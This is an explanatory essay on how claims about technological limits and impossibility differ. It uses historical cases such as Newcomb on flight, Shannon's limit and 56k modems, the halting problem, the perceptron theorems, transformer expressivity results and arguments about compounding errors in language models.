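# Claims that a technology has reached its limit and claims that further progress is impossible

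## What the two kinds of claim say

People who claim that a machine, a method or a whole field cannot or will not get past some point are broadly making one of two claims. Some say that the technology has reached its limit, meaning that the present way of doing things has little improvement left in it. Others say that further progress is impossible whatever anyone tries. Scientists, engineers and journalists have made both claims about electric light, aeroplanes, rockets and microchips, and now make them about artificial intelligence (AI).

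A sentence such as "this will never work" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them may be irrelevant to the others. The table lists four of these meanings, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with an example of what someone might have said about flying machines around 1900.

| Claim | Form | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present failure | Existing systems do not do X | No powered machine heavier than air has carried a person in sustained flight | A system that already did X at the date of the report |
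| Design limit | Systems of kind K cannot pass level L under conditions C | A flyer enlarged without any change of shape becomes too heavy to lift itself | A system of kind K that passes L while C holds |
| Plateau forecast | The best achieved performance will stop rising, or nearly stop, by date T | Flying machines will get no better after 1910 | Clear improvement after T |
| Impossibility claim | No means whatever will achieve goal G | People will never fly under power in a machine heavier than air | One success, by any means, at any time |

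A report that a technology currently fails at something needs only one qualification, its date. The report that nobody had made a sustained flight in a powered, heavier-than-air machine by 1900 is still true, even though people later did. People tend to drop the date when they retell such reports, which is how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's remarks on the chess programs of the 1960s came to be repeated as a prediction that no computer would ever play well.

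Design limits carry the most conditions, and people often leave some out when stating them. For example, the smallest pattern that light can print on a chip depends on the light and the lens used. Progress past a design limit usually comes from changing one of these conditions. Such a change is a bypass, because the underlying law or theorem stays true and the new system falls outside it.

A plateau forecast has to specify a measure, a date and roughly how small a gain counts as none. Without these, no result could refute it, and even with them, nobody can refute it before the date arrives. An impossibility claim needs only a definition of the goal, and a single success would refute it. Its defender has to produce a theorem or a law of nature that rules out every possible way of reaching the goal, because failed attempts don't prove the claim, however many there are.

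If no means can achieve a goal, then no particular design can achieve it and no existing system does. An impossibility claim therefore implies both a design limit and a present failure, but neither of these implies impossibility. A limit on one design leaves every other design open, and a present failure leaves open even the design that failed, since the next version may do better. A plateau forecast is bolder than a design limit because it covers every design built after a given date, but it neither follows from an impossibility claim nor implies one. For example, rockets can keep getting faster for a very long time without coming near the speed of light, and they can also stop getting faster next year because nobody pays for them.

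A ceiling is the highest value that a claim allows a measure to reach. Passing a ceiling refutes only the claim that set it. In *Profiles of the Future*, the science writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) quotes the astronomer William H. Pickering, who reasoned a few years after the first aeroplanes that the power a machine needs grows with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take 470 horsepower, so aeroplanes had no hope of racing a locomotive "with our present devices". By the time Pickering died in 1938, aeroplanes were flying at 400 miles an hour. The cube rule still held. Pickering's airframe would have needed a thousand times the power, or 30,000 horsepower, to fly that fast, but designers used different airframes as well as better engines. Those flights refute Pickering's ceiling but do not show that aeroplanes have no top speed, and the cube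 rule is a reason to think that any given aeroplane has one.

Flat performance is poor evidence of a physical limit. Peter Coffee, technology editor of eWeek, distinguished the claim that a mature technology is almost as good as it can get from the claim that nobody has a motive to make it much better. Performance would be flat in either case, but a change of budget can end the flatness that comes from lack of motive. Clarke gives an example from rocketry. In 1945 an atomic bomb weighed five tons, and carrying one between continents required a rocket of about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for the German V-2. The Pentagon virtually gave up on long-range rockets for almost five years, but Soviet engineers, working from the same facts and arithmetic, built the 200-ton rocket.

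Arguments about AI now contain the same mixture. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a scepticism he considers responsible, partly by listing what it avoids. His sceptic does not deny that AI systems do things they already do, which would be a mistaken claim of present failure. Nor does he make the confident plateau forecast that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, on which current systems rest) is about to "hit a wall", or the impossibility claim that human abilities have mechanisms no machine could copy even in principle. He still doubts the speed and scale of progress, but this doubt is none of the four claims, since progress slower than enthusiasts expect is still progress.

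### Newcomb on the flying machine

The eminent American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote essays on flight that are probably the most quoted wrong prediction in the history of technology, though they are better than their reputation. *McClure's* published his "Is the Airship Coming?" in September 1901. *The Independent* published "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and Newcomb reprinted it in 1906 in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*.

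The main argument in both essays is about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area to hold it up. If the original machine weighs *w* and its wings can support a total weight *S*, a machine *k* times as large in every dimension weighs *k*³*w* and its wings can support *k*²*S*. It can therefore carry a load of *k*²(*S* − *kw*), which falls to zero when *k* reaches *S*/*w*.

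Newcomb gave the example of a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. He reckoned that a machine twice the size would carry two or three buttons. Those figures imply that the original machine weighs between a quarter and a half as much as its button. In the lighter case, the load peaks at fewer than five buttons, when the machine is a little over three times its original size. Beyond five times its original size, the machine can no longer lift itself. No skill in construction can overcome this limit if the plan stays the same. The Wrights had met the same problem as boys. They recalled in *The Century* in September 1908 that each toy helicopter they built larger than the last flew worse.

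The argument is correct as a design limit, and Newcomb was careful about its main condition. When Alexander Graham Bell objected that a larger machine could be designed as, in effect, a number of small ones, Newcomb agreed and wrote that he limited the law to machines "on the same model throughout". He was less careful about speed. He explained in the same essay that a slightly tilted flat plane will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, so wing area alone does not determine what a machine can carry. He argued, however, that a machine held up by speed could never land without wrecking itself.

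The argument is weak because the law establishes an upper limit for each model but doesn't give its value. To show that this limit was below the weight of a man for every model, Newcomb needed numbers: the lift of a wing at each angle, the weight of an engine for its power, and the share of that power which a propeller puts to use. The essays contain almost none. He asks whether a machine of any size could support a human being, and answers only that we "may well hesitate" before saying yes. Yet in the last paragraph he concludes that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" can make a practicable machine in which men will fly long distances, and he considers this about as well demonstrated as a physical fact can be.

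Those qualifiers change what kind of claim Newcomb made. He said his verdict would change if we had a substance a hundred times as strong as steel together with some unsuspected force to exploit it, or a way of reversing gravity. In the magazine text, as Today in Science History transcribes it, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that would let us fly between continents. (The 1906 book has "not impossible" instead.) He therefore stated a design limit and did not rule out flight by every possible means. The limit was very broad, since it covered anything that people could build with the knowledge of 1903.

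That limit turned out to be false. On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet, with ordinary materials and a petrol engine rather than a new force. The engineer Octave Chanute, who had camped with the Wrights during their experiments, noted in *The Popular Science Monthly* (1904) that petrol motors had been growing lighter and more efficient. By their own account in *The Century*, the brothers added a method of balancing by warping the wings, tables of air pressure from their own measurements of nearly fifty surfaces, and propellers that turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier builders had managed.

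I doubt that calling the warping wing a new form of machinery helps to defend Newcomb. He ruled this out himself by writing that "mere ingenious contrivances" with present means would be as vain in future as in the past. If every new arrangement of old parts counts as a new form of machinery, no aeroplane could have refuted him.

The words "long distances" are a better defence of Newcomb's claim, though only for a few years. A flight of 852 feet is not long, but one of the Wrights' flights in 1905 covered more than six miles, and in 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911), in *Scientific American*, quoted Newcomb alongside news of the flight and pointed out that the machine used no new forces or materials, so by then at the latest his claim was false as worded.

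In 1901 Newcomb had asked for a metal so light and rigid that a huge sheet of it, a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board. The Wrights instead got stiffness by placing two wings one above the other, an arrangement earlier experimenters had worked out. It also added area without adding length, somewhat as Bell had suggested. The available data were too poor to support a complete demonstration of impossibility. According to the Wrights, recognised authorities differed by fifty per cent on the simplest quantity in the subject, the pressure of wind on a flat plate facing it.

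Newcomb also read a halt in effort as a sign of a limit. The inventor Hiram Maxim had got an aeroplane to rise from its rails, but he dropped the work after spending $100,000. Newcomb took Maxim's decision not to follow up the experiment as evidence that the difficulty was insurmountable, though it showed only that Maxim had stopped.

*The Limits of Flight* (1908), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Dominion*, summarises a new essay in which Newcomb accepts that flight is practicable but asks whether it will ever do useful work. He concludes that there may be exceptional uses, but that they would be few and unimportant. This is closer to a plateau forecast than to his earlier claim, though it gives no date, and it rests as much on the price of ocean freight as on physics.

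### Clarke's two failures and his law

Clarke's own classification, which uses Newcomb as a leading example, distinguishes failures of nerve from failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, someone has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the person handles the available facts correctly, but the vital facts are still undiscovered and the person will not admit that they might exist.

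Clarke's best case of failed nerve is a 1941 paper by the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to bring one pound of payload to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton with the fuels of his own day. He found no error in Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. In the terms above, Campbell had calculated the limit of one poor design and presented it as applying to all rockets.

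Clarke's example of failed imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know anything about the chemistry of the stars. Comte based this impossibility claim on a real design limit, since the instruments he knew could not show what stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they emit or absorb, later made stellar chemistry a routine part of astronomy.

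Newcomb fits the scheme less neatly than Clarke thought. Clarke said Newcomb lacked nerve rather than imagination, because Newcomb had allowed for new discoveries and all the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. But the Wrights recalled starting with complete faith in the published data, then discarding it after two years of experiment and producing their own. The facts Newcomb lacked were conceivable, but someone still had to measure them. The same is probably true of many disputed limits.

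Clarke drew what he later called his first law from such cases. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, but that when he "states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." Clarke described this as a "fact of observation", granted that there were exceptions, and joked that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. Because the law concerns only the speaker, it cannot identify which assumption in a given claim is false. It would count equally against a physicist who called perpetual motion impossible, though Clarke himself treated perpetual motion as absurd. Refuting a claim requires the kind of work that Clarke did on Campbell's, in which he found the assumption, showed that a rocket need not satisfy it, and redid the calculation.

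Clarke could also err in the other direction. He held that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. No failure can refute this claim, because one can always answer that people didn't want it enough. In an article from about 1970, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

### Why lists of bad predictions prove little

Clarke stated openly that he was looking at where prophets had failed. Compilers of popular lists do the same, usually without saying so. A list of a hundred failed claims of impossibility does not show whether they were drawn from 110 claims or ten thousand. To learn how often such claims fail, one has to collect them before knowing how they turned out. Timing adds to the bias because a false claim of impossibility is eventually shown to be false in public, while nothing settles a true one unless somebody finds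 a proof, so nobody has occasion to quote it.

In his 1901 essay, Newcomb defended scientists who had been ridiculed by enthusiasts for calling a rainmaking attempt absurd. Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to bring down rain with dynamite. Newcomb agreed with the scientists because explosions don't create the conditions under which air releases its moisture. He also identified a selection error that optimists make. He argued that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference when people have long sought a particular wonder and never found it. His example was squaring the circle, which mathematicians pursued for thousands of years before proving that it can't be done with ruler and compasses.

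Lists also leave out the conditions attached to claims. They usually include Newcomb's claim without his sentences about stronger materials and new forces, so a claim about a design limit reads as an unconditional denial.

Some of the quotations are made up. The best known is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which compilers attribute to Charles H. Duell, the United States commissioner of patents, in 1899. Samuel Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced how it spread. A 1981 book attributed the line to the head of the Patent Office in 1899, without naming him or giving a source. A 1984 book cited the first book and printed the line as part of Duell's 1899 report. A 1985 advertising campaign then relied on both. Sass read the report, in which Duell gives figures for the growth of patents, from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, and asks Congress to help improve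 the patent system. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, has since found the attribution to Duell in print as early as 1976. Popik also found that Duell said in 1902 that all earlier advances would look insignificant beside those of the new century.

The legend may have grown from a sentence by an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who told Congress in 1843 that the yearly advance of the arts seemed "to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Sass reports that the historian Eber Jeffery, writing in 1940, considered this a rhetorical flourish, since Ellsworth went on in the same report to name the fields in which he expected more patents. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, noted that many researchers had looked into the tale and none had found significant evidence for it. Duell's sentence still circulates. *Choice words from some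 of the worlds minds*, an online list, includes it with a note that it is almost certainly apocryphal, and the compiler admits to not having checked the quotations.

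## Proven limits and the conditions they depend on

Newcomb's law of size was sound geometry, but he had no reliable numbers to put into it. A full mathematical proof of a limit is stronger because it covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet. But anyone who uses a theorem to predict the future is also predicting that nobody will change its conditions. In the Rayleigh criterion, the rule behind the optical limit on chip patterns, one such condition is the wavelength of light.

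### Shannon capacity and the telephone modem

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proved that a noisy channel has a capacity. Below this rate, some way of coding the data makes errors as rare as one likes, and above it no way of coding does. For a channel with a bandwidth of *B* hertz, a signal of power *S* and random (white Gaussian) noise of power *N*, the capacity in bits per second is

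*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

A telephone call gets a band of about 3,100 Hz. On a good line the signal might be 35 decibels stronger than the noise, which is a power ratio of 10^3.5, or about 3,162. The base-2 logarithm of 3,163 (the ratio plus 1) is 11.63, and multiplying by 3,100 gives a limit of about 36,000 bits per second. Because of the logarithm, doubling the signal's power adds only about 3,000 bits per second.

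Modems, which turn data into tones that a telephone line can carry, came close to this figure in the 1990s. The fastest reached 33.6 kbit/s, which people took for the practical limit, according to Hackaday's *Why 56k Modems Relied on Digital Phone Lines* (2025). Linux Journal's *Internet Connections With the 56Kbps Modems* put the theoretical limit at about 35 kbit/s and attributed it to noise from the telephone network. The exchange converted calls to digital form by measuring the incoming voltage 8,000 times a second and rounding each measurement to one of 256 levels, and the rounding errors acted as noise. Most customers had worse lines. USRobotics' *Tips for High Speed Connections*, a modem maker's support page, warned that very few people got a consistent 28.8 kbit/s and that speeds of 21.6 to 26.4 kbit/s were common. The formula allows just under 26 kbit/s at 25 decibels.

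In September 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that U.S. Robotics and Rockwell were planning modems of up to 56 kbit/s. A subscriber to the Cypherpunks mailing list, who had heard that Shannon's limit was around 40 kbit/s, asked whether Shannon had been proven wrong. One reply, *Re: 56 kbps modems* (1996), came close to the explanation by pointing out that almost all American voice calls already travelled digitally between exchanges. Timothy May, another subscriber, wrongly attributed the gain to coding tricks, but he gave a good example of what would violate the theorem, which was sending a megabit per second through an audio line of about 6 kHz. By Shannon's formula, that would take a signal about 10^50 times as powerful as the noise.

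The new modems worked because an internet provider could connect to the telephone network digitally. The provider's equipment sent the network's own 8-bit codes, and the exchange nearest the customer turned these into voltages, so nothing on the way rounded the signal. The customer's modem only had to tell the voltages apart. Each code carried seven usable bits, and 8,000 codes a second gave 56 kbit/s. In notes on MIT's website, the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer explained that 56 kbit/s is above the Shannon limit for an analogue sender with this much noise, and that the provider's end has no modem. Data going the other way on the same pair of wires was still rounded, so the old limit still applied in that direction and the maximum speed remained 33.6 kbit/s.

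DSL, the broadband service that followed, increased the bandwidth instead. The copper pair between a house and the exchange can carry far more than 3,100 Hz. Hackaday's *Grandma's Phone, DSL, and the Copper They Share* (2016) explains that telephone companies limited calls to this narrow band, in which speech is still intelligible, so that they could combine many long-distance calls on one line. DSL equipment uses the frequencies that the telephone network cuts out. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, a megahertz of bandwidth would have a capacity of 11.6 Mbit/s, although copper weakens high frequencies and real lines carry less. The 36 kbit/s limit came from applying Shannon's theorem to a bandwidth that telephone companies had chosen for commercial reasons and that could be changed.

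### The halting problem

Shannon's formula describes one kind of channel, whereas the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work, concerns every possible algorithm. Some programs finish and others run forever. The theorem is that no program can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. This is a true impossibility claim in the terms of the first section.

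The proof starts by supposing that such a program, H, exists. Anyone could then write another program, D, that reads the text of a program P, uses H to find out whether P would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it halts, and it halts if H's answer is that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

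The contradiction arises because H has to answer for every program, including one built to defeat it. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary programs are hard to judge. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* describes the common misreading that nobody can tell whether a program will halt without running it. People can tell for many programs, such as a loop that counts down from ten, and for entire categories of programs.

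Even so, Byron Cook of Microsoft Research, who led a project to build a termination prover, thought that Turing's proof had in a sense scared people off working on the practical problem. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) drops the requirement that a tool always give a definite answer. A tool that always returned "unknown" would never be wrong, so the useful question is how often a tool can give a definite answer.

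The older method was to find one quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever, which is difficult for a large program. The newer method allows several quantities. Take a loop that runs while two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, are both positive. Each pass either lowers *x* by one and sets *y* to any whole number, or lowers *y* by one and leaves *x* alone. Neither number falls on every pass, but between any two points in the run, at least one of them has fallen. A theorem by the mathematician Frank Ramsey implies that an infinite run would contain an endless series of points between which the same number kept falling. A positive whole number can't keep falling forever, so the loop must end. The method works on large programs because a tool can look for such quantities piece by piece. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by the same three researchers, describes a prover for program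 fragments of more than 20,000 lines and reports experiments on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware.

None of this contradicts Turing's theorem. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), a column in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that the prover itself may run forever, and that the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will always finish.

Another condition is unlimited memory, but removing it achieves almost nothing in practice. A real computer with *m* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so waiting long enough would settle whether it halts. But a single kilobyte of memory allows 2^8192 states, and nobody can wait for that many steps.

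### The perceptron theorems

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, was an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights.

No choice of weights lets this simple perceptron compute exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The four possible inputs impose four requirements:

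| Inputs | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding *w*₁ > *t* to *w*₂ > *t* gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last line.

One extra layer removes the contradiction. One hidden unit outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is active. Another outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, which means both inputs are active. The final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is active.

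In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied perceptrons with a fixed layer of detectors in front of the weights. Each detector could compute any function of the inputs connected to it, so one detector connected to two inputs could compute exclusive-or. They therefore asked how many inputs a detector needs. Their more general result concerns parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of *n* inputs are active and is the same as exclusive-or when there are two inputs. They proved that at least one detector must be connected to all *n* inputs to compute it.

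Minsky and Papert's argument uses the fact that parity depends only on how many inputs are active. Averaging the perceptron's total over every rearrangement of the inputs therefore does not change its outputs. If no detector depends on more than *k* inputs, the averaged total is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of active inputs. It has to cross the threshold between 0 and 1 active inputs, again between 1 and 2, and so on up to *n*. A polynomial that crosses a level *n* times has degree at least *n*, so *k* must be at least *n*. They also proved that deciding whether a figure is all in one piece requires a detector whose number of inputs grows without limit as the picture gets larger.

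These theorems are still true, and they limit what networks with one layer of adjustable weights can do. Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with more layers. Their intuitive judgment was that the extension would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. They had some grounds for pessimism in 1969, because the perceptron's learning rule adjusts only the weights that lead directly to the output, and nobody had a good rule for the weights of hidden units. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) called the training of multilayer networks the field's "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back the rest. Backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, supplied a rule. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in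 the output, and then calculates how much each hidden weight contributed to the error. Minsky and Papert's judgment about multilayer networks turned out to be wrong.

Historians disagree about how much research Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* stopped. The usual account is that researchers abandoned neural networks because the book showed they could not progress. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined the book's proofs and arguments and disputed this account. He argued that it became official because symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming machines with explicit symbols and rules, was establishing itself as an institution with its own funding and authority. He described "considerable interpretative flexibility" among researchers about what the results meant. The revival of neural networks in the late 1980s led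 people to rewrite the official history. In a 1988 essay, *One AI or Many?*, Papert mocked the standard story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences in which he had a part.

Olazaran's case is persuasive about the theorems. They did not cover multilayer networks, so they could not by themselves have justified giving up on them. But the book could still have done damage. A funder who had never followed the proofs could have cut a grant because two eminent researchers called the approach sterile.

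### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation at each position separately.

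*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Each gate, called a threshold gate, checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The proof converts the transformer into such a circuit. Attention mostly consists of adding up many numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of stages, so a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

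The proof assumes that for an input of *n* tokens, the network stores each number in at most about log *n* bits, and that the small calculations within a layer need little memory. Merrill and Sabharwal considered this realistic, since earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything had relied on infinitely precise numbers. They suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would face similar limits. Because parallelism makes very large models practical to train, they saw a possible weakness in the strategy of scaling.

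Two qualifications weaken this result. Showing that a familiar problem is beyond these networks requires knowing that it lies outside TC⁰, which usually depends on an unproven conjecture. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in a time that grows as a power of the input length. Most complexity theorists expect the two to differ, in which case no such transformer can correctly solve every system of linear equations. The result is also asymptotic, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged. It applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a network may handle every input of practical length without contradicting it.

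In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limit for transformers of more than one layer that does not depend on unproven conjectures. Their task is a chain of lookups in which the result of each lookup helps determine the next. A transformer with *L* layers cannot do *L* lookups in sequence if its width (attention heads times dimension times bits of precision) is at most *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*), where *n* is the input length in tokens. A transformer with one more layer can do it at a very modest width. At practical input lengths, however, the limit excludes only widths far too small to be useful. With two layers and a million tokens, it excludes widths below about 1.06. Excluding a width of 1,000 would require an input of 10^768 tokens.

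The most important condition in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper is that the model does not take its own earlier output as input. They wrote that doing so would violate their formal setup. Language models already did this when generating text, and chain of thought makes deliberate use of it. The model writes intermediate steps, then uses them to produce its answer. The steps serve as memory, and each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

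Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. Conversely, roughly *t*² + *n*² steps are enough for a Turing machine to imitate a transformer that writes *t* tokens, where *n* is the length of the input. The table gives the consequences, with a last row from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

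| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with about log *n* bits of working memory |
| About *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve |

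A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. If the usual conjectures hold, no fixed-depth transformer can do this in one pass for series of every length, but one that outputs the order after each swap can. With unlimited steps, a transformer's remaining limits are those of computers in general, such as the halting problem.

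These positive results also depend on assumptions. The constructions use an idealised form of attention, which is divided equally among the best-matching positions, and a slightly altered way of rescaling the numbers between layers. They show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warned that the number of steps needed to cover all of P would probably be impractical with a large model.

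Later theorems changed other conditions. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length by repeating a block of layers. A transformer built this way can imitate any finite-state machine and decide whether two points in a network are connected, both of which are impossible at fixed depth under the usual conjectures. They also calculated what fixed depths can do on inputs of limited size. With 32 layers, a transformer can imitate finite-state machines on strings of up to 107 tokens and decide connectedness in networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion points. Adding four layers doubles the string length, and adding two doubles the number of points. When they trained transformers on finite-state problems, the depth the networks needed closely matched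 the theory.

A transformer can also be given extra blank tokens, which it processes in parallel with the rest of the input. London and Kanade proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) that this enlarges the set of problems a transformer of fixed depth can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that when the number of blank tokens grows as a power of the input length, such a transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it. Getting past TC⁰ takes more steps in sequence, through either repeated layers or written reasoning.

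Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that larger budgets of reasoning steps keep allowing transformers to solve new problems. If a budget of *r* steps is at least as large as the input, raising it to the power 1 + *ε*, for any *ε* above zero, lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve before. Turing machines provably solve more problems when they have more time. Because transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with limited overhead, the same must hold for transformers, at least when the increase is as large as from *t* steps to *t*⁹. Le and colleagues then extended the result to much smaller increases by adapting a classical technique, padding the input with blank symbols. The proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture about complexity classes. It implies that any fixed budget of reasoning steps is a design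 limit that a larger budget can overcome.

### Errors that accumulate

All of these constructions assume that the model performs every step correctly. Real models make mistakes, and a longer chain gives them more chances to. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this is a fatal flaw in autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time and feed each token back in. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces his posts. He reasoned that if each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Training can make *e* smaller, LeCun wrote, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely", and a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

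With an error rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of producing 100 tokens without an error, a 0.7 per cent chance for 500, and about one chance in 23,000 for 1,000. LeCun drew a broad conclusion, telling his audience that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that no error can be corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption and interviewer Lex Fridman asked whether a model might instead drift back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats both assumptions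 as empirical questions about the systems people run, many of which include a program that checks the model's work.

Success on a long task can depend heavily on whether errors can be corrected. Suppose that a model with a 1 per cent error rate per step works in blocks of 50 steps, and that a reliable checker makes it redo any faulty block, up to a total of ten attempts. Each attempt succeeds 60.5 per cent of the time, so all ten fail less than once in 10,000 blocks. A task of 1,000 steps has 20 blocks and succeeds about 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 23,000 without the checker. The model's error rate per step is unchanged, and on average it does less than twice as much work. Few real checkers are that reliable, and many kinds of work have none, so the argument still partly holds where mistakes are hard to notice.

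LeCun's formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to ask how long a chain a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the length that the model completes with probability *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent per step can complete a chain of about 69 steps half the time, since ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) ≈ 69. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chain is about 693 steps, or ten times as long. Accuracy at a single step has risen by less than one percentage point, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, so a benchmark of short questions would show almost no progress. The improvement is much less useful for tasks that need high reliability, because at an error rate of 0.1 per cent a model can complete only about 10 steps with 99 per cent reliability.

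Sinha and colleagues used the formula only as an illustration, then tested whether real models behave like it. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Since the model was given the plan and all the knowledge it needed, any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. The experiment was partly a response to claims that language models can't reason if they fail at long reasoning puzzles.

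Models that answered without writing out any reasoning did worse than a constant error rate would predict. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but their error rates also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors a model made later, an effect they called self-conditioning. Making models larger did not fix it. LeCun's assumption of independence was false for these models and led to an overestimate of their accuracy.

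The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six, which fits the theorems about transformers that answer in one pass. With written reasoning, the figure was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in every 10,000 steps.

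A running total is an easy test in some ways. The task is not truly sequential, because the model can add the numbers in any order, and it involves few of the choices that arise in real work. Sinha and colleagues said that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in practice. They also presented their findings as observations about the models of the time, which further training might change, rather than as properties of transformers.

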